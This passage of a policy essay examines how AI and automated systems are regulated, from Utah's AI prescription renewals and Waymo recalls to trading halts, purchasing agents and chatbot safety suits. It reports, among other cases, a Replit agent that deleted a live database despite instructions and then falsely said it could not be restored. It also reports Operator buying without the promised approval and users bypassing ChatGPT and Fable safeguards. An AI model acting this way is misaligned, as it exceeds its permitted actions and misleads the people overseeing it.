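The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the trial from the news, argued in a letter that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes the board's chairman, Alan Smith, who says he often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. A blood thinner prescribed to prevent strokes, for example, can kill a patient who has since developed a stomach ulcer. When the board asked for the trial to be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

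The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney test results or whether a hospital stopped one of those drugs last week. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the state considered making Doctronic obtain full medical records. It decided to require only that the company recommend this or a free video appointment, and note why patients decline. The memorandum argues that pharmacists, telehealth doctors and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with little information, and that over a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

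This is a serious argument, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke, so a strict rule on records could itself cause deaths. But the memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the trial treats. It then relies partly on the doctors' review in phase one, which is temporary, and on the exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It also proposes laboratory tests for chlorthalidone and some of the blood thinners on the list. Those specific conditions are more convincing than the general argument. The state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a doctor both after about 90 days and whenever they report signs of bleeding.

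Doctronic's responsibility for a death is less clear. The contract preserves patients' right to sue but does not require malpractice insurance. The state also agreed not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the AI's renewals. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). No court has decided whether a company like Doctronic owes patients the same duty of care as a doctor. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

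No federal regulator has stepped in. An FDA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. They regard prescription renewals as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that a bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law is at least unsettled. Utah has meanwhile gone ahead with trials by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The FDA may have to take a position soon. A federal research agency has chosen teams to build an autonomous AI agent for heart patients, which would need FDA authorisation (Shroff, 2026, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*).

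### Adopted first, tested later

Researchers can test AI systems better in medicine than in most fields, because they can assign patients at random and follow them for years. Hospitals often buy the software before anyone has run such a trial. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic medical records, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

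They applied the model to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a commonly used threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

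Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, STAT reported. A later Michigan study, published in NEJM AI in 2024, found that the original model also did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis, because it relied partly on signs of their concern, such as the tests they had ordered. The model may still have helped some patients. In a randomised trial of about 600 people at an emergency department in Cleveland, those whose alerts went to doctors and pharmacists received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Each hospital has to test the model for itself, because alerts can be useful in a department where somebody is ready to respond but a nuisance on a ward where most of them are false.

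In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in Health Affairs, 65 per cent of American hospitals used predictive models, but only 61 per cent of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. Since 2025 a federal rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how their predictive models were built and tested. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

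A licensing system could require such tests before AI treats anyone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, suggests evaluation by the FDA followed by a "digital residency" under state supervision. Doctors qualify in much the same way, but suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients, while suspending an AI system would stop every copy at once. The state would need enough doctors ready to take over the renewals, or it might hesitate to suspend the system, as the FDA hesitated to act on the Therac-25 because cancer patients depended on it.

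Makers of medical devices must report deaths that their products may have caused, a duty most industries don't have. But the duty does not cover software that doesn't meet the definition of a device, and a missed diagnosis can look like the natural course of an illness. Doctronic's contract requires it to report any harm it learns of. By spring 2026 neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. If a patient bleeds to death two months after Doctronic renews a prescription, the state will hear of it only if a relative or doctor thinks to ask who renewed it.

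## What limits apply to AI that drives, trades and buys?

Regulators can enforce limits on driverless cars better than on most commercial AI. A crash is much easier to notice than a prescription that software should not have renewed, and in the United States the company running the car has to report it. Automated share trading has even stricter limits, most of which regulators introduced after computers had taken over the work. AI agents that buy things are newer, and so far their makers and users set most of the limits.

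### Permission to drive

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. Engineers class its cars as Level 4. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, such a car needs no human driver but works only in restricted areas or conditions, known as its operating envelope. In California, a company needs the state's agreement to widen that envelope. Waymo's map of its Northern California service marks the extra area that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

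California tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it may apply to run a commercial service. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The decision depends mainly on how well officials judge the safety case, because the miles alone are weak evidence. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury are compatible with an injury rate nearly 80 times the American average in 2013. To charge fares, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which approved one Waymo filing in August, more than six months after the company submitted it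 (CPUC, 2026).

The new rules also give officials more ways to respond once the cars are on the road. Police can send the company a notice when a car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in, without suspending the whole service. A trade union has sued the DMV over the part of the rules that lets companies apply to test heavy driverless trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

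Car manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal government does not license cars before sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check them afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

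### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, its normal response to a minor collision. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

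The safe response here was to stay still, but the software could select it only if it had identified what the car had hit. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

Cruise met regulators the next day and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, citing the danger and the missing information. Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly legislative paper. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report with NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

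The permit was therefore a limit that the DMV could enforce without waiting for a court. But the car's owner held the best evidence, and the DMV took three weeks to act. Crash reporting works better when the company is candid. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later. NTSB confirmed that the car had been travelling at 17 miles an hour and that the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 miles an hour before the impact and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14.

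### Recalls by software update

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it for free. This legally counts as a recall even if no car returns to a garage.

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but relies on a person to watch the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA concluded that the company did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars new software with more warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It also opened an inquiry into the remedy, because cars with the new software had crashed too. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it, so that part was least likely to help drivers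 prone to misusing Autopilot.

Waymo owns its cars, so it can update all of them without asking anyone. Drivers in the United States must stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo's older instruction not to block buses had not caused this behaviour before, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September. Media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

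Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November, after starting on 5 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. The filing was still useful because it committed the company to a stated defect and remedy that the regulator could check. But the remedy looked incomplete, because Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

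On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The November update could not have prevented this, because it corrected a different fault. Similarly, repairing one bug in the Therac-25 left another. Human involvement made the outcome in Austin worse. A rule that kept the car still until the stop arms folded in, whatever the worker replied, would have been safer, although it could strand a car behind a broken-down bus.

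In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations suggests improvement, but many American schools close for the summer, and police do not see every offence. Human drivers set a low standard for comparison, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January.

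### Off the freeways

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April 2026 they drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

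In November three more Waymos entered a construction closure south of San Francisco. The DMV barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). News of two more recalls came on 30 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

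This was better regulation than in the Cruise case. The DMV acted within days, before anyone had died, and left the city service running. It could do so because a freeway ban is easy to define and check. Waymo had used the same method in April, after some of its cars drove into standing water. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as interim measures until it had a proper remedy.

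By Waymo's own figures, reported in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer that cause serious ones. Waymo has driven 61.5 million miles in California since 2023, according to the California State Assembly's paper. At the national rates for 2013, that much driving would produce about 47 injuries but less than one death, so the Californian record is long enough to compare injuries but not deaths. A ban on all Waymo's cars would probably have led to more injuries. A ban on freeway driving is much easier to defend, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and the record includes little evidence about them.

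### The flash crash and the limits that followed

Automated trading is rarely fatal, but it shows how regulators can impose hard limits on software that a whole industry already uses. By 2010 computers carried out most American share trading. At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May that year, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed what followed in a joint report that September. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

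The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and some shares sold for a cent. At 2.45 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of the loss. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

The Chicago exchange disputed that one seller had caused the crash, and American prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders for part of it. Regulators could act before the question was settled because the limits they chose, like the hardware interlock on the Therac-25, work whatever the cause of the error.

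In November 2010 the SEC required brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. The broker's system must automatically block an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Since 2013 each share has also had to trade within a price band. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

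Market-wide halts have also existed since 1988. Regulators revised them after the flash crash, which had not been deep enough to trigger them. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The rule on checking orders had been in force for a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth ran old code that kept sending out orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. According to the SEC's 2013 order, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades. Engineers trying to fix the problem made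 it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, so the firm built up positions worth more than $6 billion. No engineer could have approved or stopped the four million trades one by one. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, the first under the new rule.

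### Did the halts work in March 2020?

As the coronavirus spread, the 7 per cent halt stopped American share trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold, though it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. A halt gives people time to check their orders and find buyers, but prices can still fall afterwards if investors have good reason to sell.

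Critics worry that trading halts have a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling triggers it. China had this problem in January 2016, when it introduced halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent. Falling prices triggered both halts on two of the first four trading days, and China then abandoned them. The thresholds were so close together that traders had good reason to rush to sell once the first halt ended. Price bands on single shares can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 they produced 1,278 pauses, many in funds whose value traders could not work out while the shares inside them were also paused.

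An industry working group that studied March 2020 concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. But the exchanges that run the halts took part in the study, and four halts in ten days are not much evidence. Nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them. The case for the halts is still fairly good, because a 15-minute delay does most investors little harm and an uncontrolled crash can lose them a lot of money.

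### Agents that spend money

An AI agent can now search for a product, fill in the order form and pay. It can also change records in a company's software. The simplest safeguard is a spending cap, but a cap on each purchase is not enough. If an agent may spend c on each purchase and make n purchases an hour, and nobody checks on it for t hours, it can spend up to

c × n × t

An agent that can spend up to $200 per purchase and makes 30 purchases an hour could spend $360,000 over an unattended 60-hour weekend. A separate $5,000 cap on total spending would limit the loss to that amount, provided that the bank enforces the cap rather than the agent.

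A company can limit what an AI agent can do by giving it narrow permissions, such as a payment code that works at only one shop, or access that lets it read customer records but not delete them. The company can also require a person to confirm steps that can't be undone, provided the requests are rare enough that people keep reading them.

A confirmation step can fail if it relies on the agent to ask. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler told OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him, although OpenAI had said Operator would seek approval before a purchase. OpenAI admitted that the safeguard had failed. If Fowler's bank had required him to confirm the payment on his phone, Operator could not have completed the purchase without his approval.

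A more serious failure followed in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a program with an agent from Replit and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. That was the right remedy, because an agent without access to live data cannot delete it, however it interprets an instruction.

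In most cases, an AI agent's purchases bind the person or company using it. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. The act lets an individual escape the effects of some mistakes she makes when dealing with a seller's automated system. It is much less clear whether this protection covers mistakes by her own agent.

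Trades made by a program can be hard to cancel. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court considered what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the program, not what the program did later. Stock exchanges could cancel trades made at absurd prices in May 2010 because their rules allowed it, and a company that lets an AI agent buy for it would be wise to get similar terms from its suppliers.

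### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and national law. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

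The word "solely" once seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produced. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a forecast like nH Predict's could count as a decision in Europe if an insurer's staff routinely followed it. However, the right applies only after the decision has been made.

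Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Business groups objected to the cost, and the state postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new version drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review.

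### Why trades are easier to limit

| | Driving | Trading | Buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a machine can check exactly | Location, speed, time of day | Price, quantity, total exposure | Amount, seller, number of purchases |
| What takes judgement | Whether a lane is closed, what a child will do | Where to set the thresholds, whether an order is meant to deceive | Whether the goods suit their purpose |
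| Who can block the act from outside | Hardly anyone in the last second | The broker and the exchange | The bank, the seller or the user |
| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a death | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Often possible, until someone uses the goods |

A trading order contains the numbers that determine most of the damage it can do. The broker's system only has to compare two numbers to detect that an order for ten million shares exceeds a limit of ten thousand. Every order also passes through a broker and an exchange, either of which can refuse it in a fraction of a second, and wrongly refusing an order usually costs little.

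A purchase has a price and a quantity too, but they are a weaker guide to the harm it could do. Suppose a hospital's agent has to reorder heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at the lowest price. An approved supplier sells a cheaper product that is ten times as concentrated as the usual one, and the agent orders it. The order is within every cap, but it could still kill a patient if nobody on the ward notices the difference. The hospital could limit the agent to an exact list of products, but somebody who understands the drugs would have to write the list and update it whenever a supplier runs short.

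Driving software has to infer the important facts from images and other sensor data instead of receiving them as numbers. A rule about closed lanes, for example, depends on the software inferring correctly whether a row of cones closes a lane. Regulators can set exact limits on where the software makes such judgements, as California did with freeways, but these limits forbid many harmless journeys and still allow some dangerous ones. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when children arrive and leave. A car that complied could still have met the bus of 12 January, because that bus was collecting children along its route, on an ordinary street with a 35-mile-an-hour limit.

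## What can still be changed in an AI system after release?

Waymo could install its school-bus update in every car within two weeks because it owned them all. The chance of correcting a fault in an AI model after release also depends mostly on who holds the copies.

### Who holds the copies

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet, as they do with ChatGPT. The provider can replace it for everyone in a day, but a bad update spreads just as fast. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they proposed, and began withdrawing it three days later.

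An embedded model is a copy or fixed version that a customer has built into its own product, such as a hospital's record system. The developer can offer a correction, but the customer decides when to install it. A hospital may sensibly wait until it has tested a retrained model, while other customers never get round to installing it. In 2023, about two years after programmers fixed a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a component of many business programs, the software company Sonatype found that nearly a quarter of new downloads were still of vulnerable versions. If the product sends its requests to the developer's computers, the developer can force the change by retiring the old version. It cannot do this when the model runs on the customer's own machines, as Claude models do on the Pentagon's classified systems.

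An open-weight model is a set of trained parameters that the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Suppose people use a model a million times a day when its developer discovers that it sometimes gives dangerous advice. The provider hosts 80 per cent of these uses and fixes them in a day. Another 15 per cent take place in customers' products, and half of these get the fix within 30 days. The last 5 per cent are of open-weight copies that nobody ever fixes.

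| | Hosted | Embedded | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs a fix | The provider | The customer | Each person with a copy |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes, within hours | Only if it runs on the developer's computers | No |
| Uses a day (illustrative) | 800,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Uses a day without the fix after 30 days | 0 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| Total uses without the fix over 30 days | 800,000 | About 3.4 million | 1.5 million |

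After a month, 125,000 uses a day still lack the fix. The last row assumes that customers install it at a steady pace. On that assumption, hosted use accounts for only a seventh of the uses without the fix, although it makes up four-fifths of all use. Because customers in this example are slow to install the fix, their products account for about 60 per cent of the uses without it, more than open-weight copies do. If all customers installed it within a week, again at a steady pace, the total number of uses without the fix would halve, from about 5.7 million to 2.8 million.

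The shares are invented, and the count assumes that users don't switch between copies of the model. If the fix makes the hosted model refuse something that users want, some of them will switch to a copy without the fix. If 5 per cent of hosted uses moved in this way, the daily figure would rise from 125,000 to 165,000.

### Chatbots and suicidal users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the model he used, GPT-4o, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations but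 used it only to block requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than a hundred times to seek help and that he had got round its safeguards.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about protections it hoped to improve, and conceded that the existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations. That is a serious weakness, because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours.

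Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users were at risk. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week. These estimates do not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since many people have such thoughts and some will type them into whatever they use every day.

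OpenAI could change the model for all of these people at once. In September 2025 it announced a 120-day programme and began to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). From the end of that month, parents could link their accounts to their children's and receive a warning if a child seemed to be in danger. An updated model followed on 3 October, less than six weeks after the suit but almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, so the technical work was evidently not the cause of the delay.

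By OpenAI's own measurements, the update helped. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model complied with the company's rules in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. Mental health experts who compared 630 answers found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations, where it had admitted a weakness in August. It estimated that answers that broke its rules had become 65 per cent rarer in real use.

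The last figure is the most relevant, but it is also the hardest to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people receives one important answer a week. A 65 per cent reduction would leave 42,000 bad answers a week if 10 per cent were bad before, and 4,200 if 1 per cent were. The experts also agreed on which answers were acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so part of any measured change may come from who did the rating.

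OpenAI points out that rare conditions are hard to detect without false alarms. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the 1.2 million people at risk, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, would flag about nine million users a week, eight million of whom would not be at risk. Such a detector is accurate enough to justify showing users a helpline number, which does little harm to those who do not need it, but not to justify sending the police.

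### Age limits

A provider can change what its model answers, but it usually does not know who is typing. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating from users' behaviour whether they were under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules for teenagers, which adults can lift by proving their age. This is a sensible default, since making an adult take a selfie does less harm than giving a child the adult version.

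Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went further and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations from 25 November 2025. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of using the service, had sued the company in October 2024. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could lose them more easily than OpenAI could. A full ban also avoids judging each conversation, but it still depends on knowing a user's age, and a teenager can move to a companion app with no such rule. Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, settled with the Setzer family and several others in January 2026.

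Bans on individual users have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept a man's account blocked after his former girlfriend accused him of stalking her. A court could not so easily stop him from using a model on his own laptop. Users may also get around account blocks. According to Edelson PC, plaintiffs in separate suits over a mass shooting allege that the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations.

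### State laws and outside tests

New York was the first state to require providers of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Its law has been in force since 5 November 2025. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, adds that providers must publish their procedure and remind children every three hours to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, it requires providers to report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service.

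Those reports will be a poor measure of safety, because a provider could raise the number by showing the helpline to everyone. Neither law requires an outsider to test whether the procedure works. Both laws are written for companion chatbots, so a provider could argue that they don't apply to a general assistant.

Outside tests have been less favourable than OpenAI's. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported results for 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of them, and the older GPT-4o to 43 per cent. OpenAI objected that the testers had used a version from before the October update and had bypassed some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. Both objections are fair, but the result also shows that a newer model is not automatically safer. The second also matters for embedded models,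 because a company that builds the model into its own app may not get the protections OpenAI adds to ChatGPT.

A month later Common Sense Media, which advises parents, and psychiatrists from Stanford tested ChatGPT and three rivals. The chatbots had become better at answering explicit statements about suicide but still missed warning signs that built up over a long, realistic conversation. This fits the weakness OpenAI admitted in August and casts some doubt on its 95 per cent figure, although the two tests used different conversations. The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler got round the parental controls in about five minutes by opening a new account.

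These tests all covered 2025 systems that OpenAI has since replaced, and none measured whether fewer people harmed themselves. To find that out, researchers would have to compare hospital and death records with conversation records, which OpenAI holds.

### The Raine case in 2026

A court could order some of this disclosure, but the process would be slow. On 3 February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the merger and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The merger spares twelve judges from deciding the same questions, but his opposition is understandable because his case, which was the first, now has to move with the rest.

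By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50, and years of litigation (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers on 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the families, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

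State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and a federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That may be easier to prove than the Raines' claim, because a state does not have to show what caused one boy's death.

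The threat of these suits has probably done more than any ruling so far. OpenAI changed its model within weeks of the first suit, and Character.AI closed its chats to children before any trial. But a company can reverse such changes unless a settlement or a law prevents it.

### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

Governments can also make a provider withdraw a hosted model altogether. At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported at 12.25 the next morning that both models were off, so the withdrawal took at most about seven hours.

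American customers also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. OpenAI has the same problem checking users' ages. If a provider cannot identify the users an order covers, it must apply the order to everyone to comply.

The government apparently issued the order because there was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls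 Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its order, so outsiders could not judge which side was right. If Anthropic was right, the order took two products off the market while people could still use other models to find the same flaws.

*Fable's return and fallout* reports that the government let selected public bodies use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future releases. General access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited a little longer.

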